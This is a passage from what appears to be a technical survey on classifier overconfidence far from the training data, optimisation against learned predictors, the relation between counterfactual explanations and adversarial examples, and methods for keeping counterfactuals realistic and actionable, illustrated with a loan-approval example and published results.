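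Hein and colleagues took random noise and increased α until the score reached 0.999. The median α needed was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of these inputs weren't valid images, because they had pixels brighter than white. But when they cut the values back to the valid range, more than 98 per cent of the inputs still scored above 0.95 in all four networks.

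Another test started from noise images and used gradient ascent to find the highest score for any class, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, unaltered noise had an average top score of 0.463, which would have looked reassuring in an ordinary test. After the search, the average was 1.000, although the images still looked nothing like digits. Testing a model on random odd inputs therefore reveals little about how it will score the odd inputs that a search finds.

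Unlike a ReLU network, a radial basis function network gives every class a score that approaches 1/K far from the training data, where K is the number of classes. It adds up terms of the form e^(−γ·distance²), one for each training case, and all of them approach zero as the distances grow. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from how ReLU networks compute their logits, and other kinds of classifier can avoid it.

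### Can anyone repair the score?

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. In the two-class example, T = 2 halves the lead, so the network reaches 0.999 at α = 158 instead of 89. A larger T raises the required α further but also lowers the scores of ordinary cases, and with any fixed T the network still reaches 0.999 if α is large enough.

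Hein and colleagues' own remedy changes the training. Half of each batch consists of noise images, and for each of them the program first searches for the nearby image with the highest confidence and then trains the network to be less confident there. These are the average top scores, where 0.1 means that the network favours none of the ten classes:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | With the change |
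|---|---|---|
| MNIST: genuine digits | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| MNIST: noise | 0.463 | 0.100 |
| MNIST: optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10: genuine photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10: optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10: photographs of other classes, from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The change removed the false confidence around noise with almost no loss of accuracy. Its effect varied on photographs of things the network was not trained to recognise. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average top score fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on photographs of house numbers. It stayed the same on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the network's own training images. The theorem still applies. The scaling needed for a score of 0.999 rose enormously on MNIST but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

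Another approach is to account for uncertainty about the weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treat the weights of the last layer as normally distributed around their trained values. For two classes, a good approximation is

adjusted logit = logit / √(1 + (π/8) · variance of the logit)

Far from the data, the logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio approaches a constant and the score stays below 1. Suppose each of the loan model's three weights has a standard deviation of 1. At the corner (3, −3, 3), the variance is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, and the adjusted score is 0.984 instead of 0.999999. Further out in the same direction, it never exceeds 0.990. This is consistent with the theorem, but a score that high wouldn't warn a reader that the input is far from the data. *An Infinite-Feature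 Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) makes the same criticism, that the limit can be far from 0.5, and proposes an extension to address it.

A stronger guarantee needs a model of where the data lie. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, estimate two densities for each input, which measure how common such inputs are in the task's own data and among unrelated inputs. The final score is an average of the network's score, weighted by the first density, and 1/K, weighted by the second, where K is the number of classes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives an input a score of 0.99. If the input is 100 times as common in the task's data, the final score is 0.98. If it is 100 times as common among unrelated inputs, the final score is 0.11. The paper uses mixtures of normal distributions for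 both densities and makes those for unrelated inputs wider, so the second density dominates far from the data and the score provably approaches 1/K.

That guarantee helps little with unfamiliar images close to the data, because such mixtures are too crude to tell them apart from the data. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) replace the densities with a small second network that estimates the probability q that an input belongs to the task. The final score can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and q = 0.05, no score can be above 0.145, whatever the main network computes. The second network is simple enough that one can calculate an upper limit on q over a whole neighbourhood of an input.

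They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the genuine CIFAR-10 photograph had higher confidence than the house number. An attacker could change each pixel of the house number by up to 0.01:

| Training | Accuracy | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
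| Hein and colleagues' change | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| With the second network | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

Hein and colleagues' change performs much worse here than in their own tests, which used optimised noise. Meinke and colleagues started from photographs of unrelated things and used a larger set of attacks. Their guarantee holds against every attack of this size, but 53 per cent is only slightly better than chance. The guarantee also depends on having suitable examples of unrelated inputs for training. For a loan model, somebody would have to decide what an applicant from outside the data looks like.

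### The best of many candidates

A high score can mislead even when every candidate is ordinary, because a search for the highest score favours candidates that the model overrates by mistake. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate products, each with a true 50 per cent chance of success (a logit of 0), and the model's logits have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Most candidates score between 0.27 and 0.73, but the company picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.24 on average, so the chosen product scores about 0.96 even though its true chance of success is still 50 per cent.

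Searching harder makes this worse. The highest score is about 0.82 with 10 candidates, 0.92 with 100, and 0.99 with a million. A gradient search doesn't need many candidates, because it follows any error that raises the score.

Whether calibration would have prevented this depends on where the candidates come from. Suppose the company's past products had varied a lot, with true logits that had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Calibrating the model on those products would multiply its logits by about 0.7 to allow for the errors. If the new candidates varied as much as the old ones, the company could trust the winner's calibrated score, even after picking the highest of 1,000. But the new candidates are all equally good, so every difference between their scores is error, and calibration lowers the winner's score only from 0.96 to 0.91.

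A high score can also belong to a very narrow peak. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can be arbitrarily confident at a point and still change arbitrarily sharply right beside it. The proof constructs a classifier whose logit in one direction is A − n·distance, with A and n free to choose. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the score is 0.99995 at the point and 0.00005 at a distance of 0.02. If a factory can't reproduce a recipe to within 0.02, that peak is useless even if the model is right about it. Scoring small random variations of the top-scoring input takes little compute and reveals many such peaks, though it can miss a sharp drop in a single direction.

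### Designing against a learned predictor

Protein and materials designers face both problems, because they search for the best of many candidates and the search takes them away from the data. In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019), David Brookes, Hahnbeom Park and Jennifer Listgarten studied this in simulated protein design, using a stand-in for the true property to check the results. Searches that relied on the predictor everywhere tended to raise the predicted value without raising the true one as much. Their method draws candidates from a generative model of known proteins and favours those with high predictions, but it keeps a candidate's weight low if the generative model assigns it a low probability.

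Staying close to known examples limits what a designer can discover. Clara Fannjiang and Listgarten's *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020) instead retrains the predictor as the search moves, using the same data but giving more weight to examples that resemble the current candidates. This can help only while some examples still resemble the candidates, because reweighting adds no new measurements.

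In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Brandon Trabucco and colleagues train the predictor to be cautious about the inputs a search would find. During training, they run gradient ascent on the predictor, collect the resulting inputs, and lower the predictions for them relative to those for real data. Hein and colleagues' adversarial training similarly lowers confidence around noise. Trabucco's method did better overall than several earlier ones across tasks that included proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. These comparisons mostly relied on simulators or models fitted to larger datasets to score the results, so they are weaker evidence than laboratory tests.

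Averaging several models in an ensemble is a simpler remedy. If four models have independent errors, averaging their logits halves the standard deviation of the error, and the top scorer among the 1,000 equal candidates scores 0.83 instead of 0.96. But models trained on the same data share many of their errors. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the top scorer still scores 0.93.

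Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images that fool one network also fool another. Of the images evolved to score highly on one ImageNet network, 64 per cent received the same label from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights, though only 6 per cent scored above 0.99 on both. Fooling three different networks at once was harder, but an evolutionary search that had to raise their average score still reached 0.9 for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

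A designer can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between several models. Suppose five models give one candidate an average logit of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and another an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1 and 1.7, so the second candidate ranks higher. This works better with logits than with scores, because far from the data several ReLU networks can all give the same class a score near 1, so their scores hardly differ. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that common measures of uncertainty, including ones based on several ReLU networks, approach fixed values as an input moves ever farther from the data. A candidate ten times as far away therefore needn't look any more uncertain. A direct penalty for distance, like the λ · ‖x‖² in the loan model, keeps growing, but the designer has to choose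 the distance measure and the penalty's weight.

Some statistical guarantees do cover designed inputs. In *Conformal prediction under feedback covariate shift for biomolecular design* (2022), Fannjiang and colleagues construct ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability, even though the designs depend on the training data. The designer must know how likely the search was to propose each candidate. This is possible when the program samples from an explicit distribution, but not for most gradient searches. The ranges can become too wide to be useful if the designs are far from the training data.

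Real tests don't depend on any of these assumptions. The 20 highest-scoring of the company's 1,000 products have an average score of about 0.91, which predicts 18 successes, but if the company makes and tests them, about 10 will succeed. Adding those 20 results to the training data corrects the model where its errors led the search to the wrong products. The company should then test the highest-scoring products from the next round too, because the new search will again select for whatever errors remain.

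## What separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example?

A search for the nearest input that a classifier labels differently can find that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved if they earned £15,000 more. The same kind of search can also make a classifier mislabel a photograph. In a well-known case described by Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a change too small for people to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon with a score of 0.993. Researchers present the loan result as an explanation of the model and the panda result as a failure of it, although the same optimisation problem can produce both. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this the explanatory divide. A lender needs to know whether a counterfactual shows applicants how to qualify for a loan or how to fool the model.

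### Distance, realism and meaning

Wachter and colleagues see no mathematical difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. They think adversarial examples make poor explanations because the attacks use distance measures that favour tiny changes to many features, and because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual that raises an applicant's income describes someone who could exist, whereas the altered panda image may not be one that a camera could produce.

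Changes to images can be so hard to see partly because images have many features. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If a linear classifier gives each one a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the logit by about 3. The loan applicant needed the same rise, but had to change income and years in the job by two thirds of a standard deviation each.

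Browne and Swift reject both reasons Wachter and colleagues give. Some attacks change a single pixel, the sparsest change possible, and the result still explains nothing. Other altered images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the print, so they can occur in the world.

Their own answer is that the features in a loan application mean something to people and pixels don't. An applicant understands "if your income had been £45,000", but not "if this pixel had been redder". They suggest that explanations of image classifiers could refer to units inside the network instead. For example, the network would have labelled a picture "car" instead of "building" if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This works only if the units have clear meanings, and many don't. Researchers found one that responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

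Freiesleben objects that attacks also exist on data whose features everyone understands. For example, an applicant who declares two more pets than she owns changes a feature as easy to understand as income. One method for attacking tabular models changes features that experts have identified as irrelevant to the decision.

### Does an adversarial example have to be wrong?

Freiesleben draws the line at misclassification. He builds his definitions from the idea of an alternative, which is any input that the model puts in a different class from the starting case:

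- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from the starting case.
- An adversarial is an alternative within a chosen distance ε that the model also misclassifies, meaning that its class differs from the true one.

An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. To show that the two are not the same, Freiesleben imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is right about every image that has a true class. This classifier has no adversarial examples because it misclassifies nothing, but a search that starts from a 3 can still find a counterfactual, the nearest image that it classifies as a 9.

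The argument works only if an adversarial example must be misclassified. It also doesn't establish that the counterfactuals would be good explanations. Some scrawls fall between a clear 3 and a clear 9, and even experts can't agree on them, but the perfect classifier has to put each one in some class. The nearest counterfactual to a clear 3 is right where the class changes, so it will probably be one of these scrawls and not a clear 9.

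Under Freiesleben's definitions, an input with no true class can be a counterfactual but never an adversarial example. Static that digit networks score at 0.9999 is therefore not an adversarial example under these definitions, although Buckner counts it as one.

Loans are harder because it isn't obvious what the true class is. If the true class is whether the person would repay, nobody observes it for applicants who are refused. Suppose the woman who invents two pets would have repaid. The model's new prediction is correct, so her application isn't adversarial under the definition, even though she lied to get the loan. If the class means only "gets a loan", Browne and Swift point out that no truth exists outside the lender's decision. In that case, the model can't misclassify anyone.

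Freiesleben considers closeness to the original input a second, less important difference. An attacker can use any altered input that is close enough, and may prefer one further past the boundary because it often works on other models too. But an explanation that isn't the nearest one can mislead. Suppose a program tells the loan applicant that she would have been approved if she had 1.5 more in income and were a man. This is true, but the model ignores sex, so the nearest solution would have left it out. Freiesleben therefore warns against borrowing attack methods that don't look for the nearest input.

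He also admits that attacks on images produce misclassified inputs more or less by accident, since the optimisation problem doesn't require an error. Training images from different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input that the model puts in a new class is usually unlike anything in its training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. He suggests defining an adversarial example as a small change to features that have no causal influence on the true class. That would cover the invented pets, but it requires knowing what causes repayment, and a causal description may not make sense for pixels.

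Researchers still use different tests to tell the two apart. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which uses both kinds of input to train a model, treats counterfactuals with very small changes as adversarial examples, regardless of misclassification. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) requires that the person receiving an explanation can perceive the change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) likewise contrasts imperceptible noise with meaningful changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the new input still resembles the data.

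These tests disagree about simple cases:

| Change that flips the decision | Is the new class wrong? | Can a person see the change? | Do the changed features mean something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant earns more and would now repay | No | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant who would default invents two pets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faint noise turns a panda into a "gibbon" | Yes | No | No |
| One bright pixel changes a photograph's label | Yes | Yes | No |

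Freiesleben counts the invented pets as an adversarial example, but they also show that the model rewards pets, which a developer would want to know. An input can therefore be both an adversarial example and a useful explanation.

### Do the two kinds of method find the same inputs?

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods themselves. Two of the attacks they chose use gradients. For a linear model, DeepFool needs only one step, which is the formula for the nearest solution from the section on gradients. It changes the loan applicant's income, debt and years by (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). The other attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimises

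c · max(0, −2 · logit(x')) + ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change and c sets the weight of the penalty. As long as the applicant is still refused, the minimum is at δ = c · w, where w again stands for the model's weights. With c = 0.2, the logit rises only from −3 to −1.2. With c = 1/3, it reaches 0 and δ equals DeepFool's answer. The penalty is then zero, so a larger c changes nothing.

With squared L2 distance, Wachter and colleagues' method stops just short of this answer and approaches it as the weight of the distance term shrinks towards 0. For a linear model, all three methods therefore lead to the same input. Pawelczyk and colleagues' formula for a weight that should make the match exact is wrong because their proof leaves out a factor. For the loan model, the formula gives a weight of 1.125, but with that weight the logit stops at −0.33, so the lender would still refuse the loan.

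They also compared two methods that search through a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic case. C-CHVAE searches for counterfactuals and NAE for adversarial examples, but both look for a small change to the list that gives the resulting case a different class. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generative model and every feature may change.

The experiments used three datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (criminal justice) and German credit. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them and then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for small neural networks:

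| Counterfactual method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues (gradient) | Carlini–Wagner (gradient) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues (gradient) | DeepFool (gradient) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and colleagues (gradient) | NAE (generative) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE (generative) | Carlini–Wagner (gradient) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE (generative) | DeepFool (gradient) | 0.65 | 0.63 |
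| C-CHVAE (generative) | NAE (generative) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the German credit dataset, C-CHVAE's correlation was 0.99 with NAE and 0.72 with each of the gradient attacks. How a method searches therefore affected the result more than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

The set-up made agreement more likely, because all the methods used L2 distance and could change every feature, and the two generative methods shared a generative model. Wachter and colleagues recommend a weighted L1 distance instead, and an explanation for a real applicant would keep age fixed. Under L1, one nearest solution for the loan applicant is to raise income by 1.5 and change nothing else, and this solution has a rank correlation of only 0.5 with DeepFool's answer.

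The measure also doesn't account for the size of the changes. The change (0.6, −0.3, 0.6) correlates perfectly with DeepFool's answer but leaves the applicant just short of approval. Nobody knows the true outcomes for the altered people, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of these inputs are adversarial in Freiesleben's sense.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

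So far, adversarial examples have looked like errors that a better model wouldn't make. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. They call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

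average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if this stays above 0 even when an attacker makes the worst small change allowed to every image.

Suppose a faint pattern has a strength of +0.005 in every photograph of a cat and −0.005 in every photograph of a dog. The sign of the pattern predicts the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can turn a cat's +0.005 into −0.005. A visible feature, such as the shape of the ears, might have a strength of +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. The same attack lowers a cat's value only to 0.49. Ordinary training rewards a model for using either feature.

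To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They took photographs from CIFAR-10 and changed each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class. They then gave the image that wrong class as its label. A person would see a cat labelled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels:

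| Training images | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row was right 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten classes. If every cat in the training set has the label "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will call real cats deer and be wrong almost every time. The network must therefore have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for ordinary photographs.

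The result for random labels is weaker evidence because the attack may add a faint trace of deer ears to every image labelled "deer", even though ear-shaped features start out unrelated to the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that visible features of this kind could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. When every cat is labelled "deer", a faint trace can't outweigh the clearly visible cat, so such traces don't explain the result in the last row.

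An image that fools one network often fools another, partly because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests of five network designs, the designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool with images made for the original network.

### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this account doesn't cover every case. He searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, keep the correct class. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary gradient attack, using changes of limited L2 length:

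| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on the mislabelled images | 33.2% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's images fool the target network almost every time by exploiting its quirks, but they contain nothing that helps another network classify real photographs.

He also built a problem with no faint patterns to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, but changes of 0.01 fooled a network that had memorised nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Stopping training early gave a robust network.

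Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that some adversarial examples are bugs, but they maintain that standard attacks also exploit useful patterns, so fixing the bugs won't remove the problem. A developer can test a particular altered image on several separately trained networks. If most of them make the same mistake, the image probably exploits a pattern in the data.

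Researchers still don't agree on why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, if a network stores three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, lowering two of them by 1 each raises the reading of the third by 1, even though the third feature itself hasn't changed. In small artificial networks, reducing this overlap made the networks more robust, and training them to be robust reduced the overlap. Robust training also reduced the overlap in ResNet18, a standard image network, but Gorton and Lewis didn't test whether reducing the overlap made that network more robust.

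The two accounts may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On artificial data, where the non-robust features were known, the network dropped exactly those. This is harder to check on real photographs, where the non-robust features aren't known in advance.

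### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

A pattern that predicts well may not belong to the object in the picture. Buckner compares such patterns to lens flares, which can help with prediction but are produced by the camera. He wants a theory that separates such artefacts from real properties that people don't perceive. The line between what people and networks perceive also isn't sharp. In one study he cites, altered images fooled people who had limited time to look. In another, people shown meaningless images guessed the networks' labels more often than chance.

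The dispute affects what a counterfactual for an image should show. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the search can become an adversarial attack, whose result is valid and close but not plausible. It regards such a result as untrustworthy because it fails to highlight the features that would need to change. This reasoning is wrong for a network that relies on faint patterns. Adding the adversarial noise does change the decision, and it may do so by altering patterns that the network uses on ordinary photographs.

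A program can restrict its search to visible changes, such as adding a smile to a face. The resulting explanation can be true of the model, but it leaves out the smaller change that would also have flipped the decision. A user who sees only the smile may conclude that the model classifies faces the way people do. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. They propose changing how the model is trained, for example through the adversarial training described in the previous section.

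## How can the search be kept to realistic and achievable inputs?

The nearest solution may describe a person who doesn't exist, or one whom the applicant can't become. A solution is plausible if such an input occurs in reality, and actionable if the applicant can make the changes it requires.

A solution can be plausible but not actionable, or the reverse. If a 35-year-old is told that a 25-year-old with the same record would get the loan, the solution is plausible, but the applicant can't become younger. The same applicant could open 40 savings accounts, but if no customer has ever had that many, no data supports the classifier's score for the result. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives a less obvious example, in which a lender tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. The higher salary is plausible because many people earn that much, but this applicant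 may have to gain new skills first.

### Turning rules into constraints

Parmentier and Vidal show how to write the common rules about achievable changes as constraints. In this table, x is the applicant's present value and x' the proposed one, and a category or qualification counts as 1 if the person has it and 0 otherwise:

| Kind of rule | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | Place of birth can't change | x' = x |
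| One-way feature | Age can't fall | x' ≥ x |
| Linked numbers | A new degree takes at least three years | age' − age ≥ 3 · (degree' − degree) |
| Linked categories | Doctors and nurses hold a diploma or a degree | diploma' + degree' ≥ doctor' + nurse' |
| Limited resource | The applicant has 12 months | months needed ≤ 12 |

For a 30-year-old without a degree, the third rule allows a solution that includes a degree only if the age is at least 33. The rule accounts for the time it takes to earn a degree, but it doesn't establish that the degree would raise the person's income.

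An exact solver never returns a solution that breaks such a constraint. Some other methods only penalise violations, so violations can still occur. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a neural network to propose solutions and adds a penalty during training whenever a proposal lowers someone's age. On the Adult income data, only 75 per cent of the proposals obeyed this rule, although the abstract refers to guaranteeing feasibility. The constraint age' ≥ age would have excluded the other 25 per cent. A second version, trained on a rule that more education requires a higher age, obeyed that rule 83 per cent of the time.

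### Limiting how unusual a solution may be

Nobody can write down every rule that makes a combination of features realistic, so most methods learn from the data which combinations are common. An isolation forest does this with random trees. Each tree takes a random sample of cases and splits it at random points until every case is alone. Unusual cases end up alone after few splits. With incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 100 thousand pounds, a random first split between 20 and 100 has a 75 per cent chance of falling above 40 and separating the richest person from the rest. The person who earns 30 thousand always needs at least two splits. The average number of splits needed to isolate a case, taken over many trees, measures how ordinary it is.

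Parmentier and Vidal train an isolation forest on real cases of the desired class and require every solution to reach a minimum average depth. They set the minimum so that 10 per cent of the training cases would fail it. Since an isolation forest consists of trees, their solver can encode it in the same way as the classifier and still prove that its answer is the nearest one allowed. They tested 20 starting cases per dataset:

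| Dataset | Nearest solutions that pass the test | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 25% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Phishing | 35% | 0.78 | 2.40 |
| Student performance | 40% | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Adult (income) | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
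| Spam | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The solver minimises distance. On the credit card data, none of the nearest solutions met the requirement, and the nearest ones that did were about 19 times as far away. The requirement made no difference on the news and spam data.

These shares depend heavily on the set-up. When Khouna and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with new forests and without rules on age and sex, 70 per cent of the nearest solutions on the credit card data passed the test, but only half of those on the spam data did. Enforcing the test raised their solver's median time from 1–12 seconds to 9–43 seconds, depending on the dataset.

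### FACE: a route through real cases

An isolation forest checks where a solution lies but not whether anything lies between it and the applicant. FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, returns a real case that the applicant can reach through a chain of other real cases:

1. Connect every two cases whose distance is at most ε, unless the step would break a rule, for example by lowering age.
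2. Give each connection a cost, which is its length times −ln(density). The density, a number between 0 and 1, measures how common cases are around the midpoint of the connection, so steps through sparse regions cost more.
3. Mark as targets the cases whose score and density are high enough.
4. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to any target.

Take the loan applicant with a logit of −3 and four other customers who all have the same debt. They differ from the applicant, A, only in income and years in the job, measured in standard deviations:

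| Customer | Income above A's | Years above A's | Score | Direct distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| E | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.36 |

With a threshold of 0.5, D and E are the targets. With ε = 0.6, the only connections are A–B, B–C, C–D and C–E, each 0.5 long. Suppose the density is 0.4 at the midpoints of the first three connections but only 0.05 at the midpoint of C–E, because few customers have that combination of income and years. The first three connections then have a weight of 0.46 each, and the last has a weight of 1.50. The total weight is 1.37 for the route to D and 2.41 for the route to E, so FACE recommends D, although E is nearer to A.

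If this applicant can't add more than 1 to their years in the job, the program deletes the connection to D and recommends E. With ε = 0.4 there are no connections, so FACE finds no solution. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a solution appears. Requiring realism again makes the recommended change larger. Raising income and years by 0.75 each would have been enough for approval, at a distance of 1.06, so D is 35 per cent further away than necessary.

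If ε, the limit on step length, is relaxed too far, FACE can propose paths that cross gaps in the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) notes that practical versions of FACE may estimate the density of a step from its midpoint alone, so they can miss a gap elsewhere along a long step. Memory also limits the method, because the program stores an entry for every pair of cases, which makes 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 customers. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore ran FACE on only a sample of its data, which removes cases that a path could have passed through.

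The chain also doesn't show that anyone ever moved from B's position to C's, because B and C are different people and the data may record each of them only once. Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE on artificial data and on images of digits, where it found a route from a 0 through a series of other zeros to an 8. They left it to later work to test whether its routes match the changes that people really make.

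### Searching in a compressed space

FACE can only return cases already in the data, but a variational autoencoder can produce new ones. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a case into a short list of numbers called its code, and a second, the decoder, turns a code back into a case. After training on real cases, the decoder tends to produce combinations of feature values like those in the data.

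*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) presents C-CHVAE, which the previous section compared with an attack of the same kind. C-CHVAE encodes the applicant and samples random codes outwards from that code, as the growing spheres method does. It then decodes each sample and runs the classifier on the result. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that protected features keep their original values throughout.

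Suppose an autoencoder compresses loan applicants to a single number z, and its decoder computes

income = z, debt = 0.5 − z, years = 0.5 + z

Our applicant has the code −0.5, which decodes to (−0.5, 1, 0). The logit of a decoded case is 5z − 0.5, so it reaches 0 at z = 0.1. The solution is (0.1, 0.4, 0.6), which raises income and years by 0.6 each and lowers debt by 0.6. The distance is 1.04, slightly more than the shortest possible distance of 1. But the search cannot find a solution that raises income alone, because this decoder always changes all three features together.

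When the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, C-CHVAE stops and reports that no solution is consistent with the data. If no customer's code were above 0.05, it would find nothing for our applicant. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that the method also fails on some tasks where the fixed features are strongly related to the changeable ones.

REVISE, a related method, adjusts the code by gradient descent instead of sampling. According to *TABCF* (2024), both methods round categories to whole values after every step, and in its experiments, this biased which types of feature changed.

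Markou and colleagues, whose own network is also an autoencoder, compared several methods on two datasets about income. These are some of their results:

| Method | Adult, 9 features: desired class reached | Adult: features changed | Census, 41 features: desired class reached | Census: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, by random sampling | 94% | 3.5 | 98% | 9.4 |
| FACE | 83% | 5.5 | 70% | 12.4 |
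| C-CHVAE | 100% | 6.3 | 48% | 19.7 |
| FCx, with the age rule | 100% | 4.7 | 100% | 10.5 |

FACE and C-CHVAE, the two older methods that look for realistic results, changed more features than DiCE and failed much more often on the larger dataset. FACE should return only cases that the classifier already puts in the desired class, so some of its failures probably come from the software or its settings. FCx avoided such failures, but an outlier test flagged 396 of its solutions on the census data, compared with 30 for DiCE.

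### Realistic changes to images

For images, diffusion models have replaced the autoencoder. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) starts by adding half as much noise to the original photograph as it would take to erase it. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps. At each step, the program estimates the clean image, runs the classifier on that estimate, and shifts the image a little towards the desired class and a little back towards the original. In one example, mashed potato becomes guacamole while the bowl stays the same.

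Guiding the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier produced almost no visible change. The classifier's gradient pointed towards the faint patterns that adversarial attacks use, and the diffusion model didn't remove them. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, adversarially trained classifier, whose gradient points towards visible changes. The program follows the second classifier's gradient if it is within 30 degrees of the first one's, and otherwise follows the closest direction within that limit. A small step at 30 degrees to the first classifier's gradient still raises that classifier's log score by 87 per cent (cos 30°) as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

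They compared their method with two others, using a classifier that was itself adversarially trained and so needed no helper. One competitor searches the pixels directly within a fixed distance, and the other, Blended Diffusion, is an image-editing method that they adapted:

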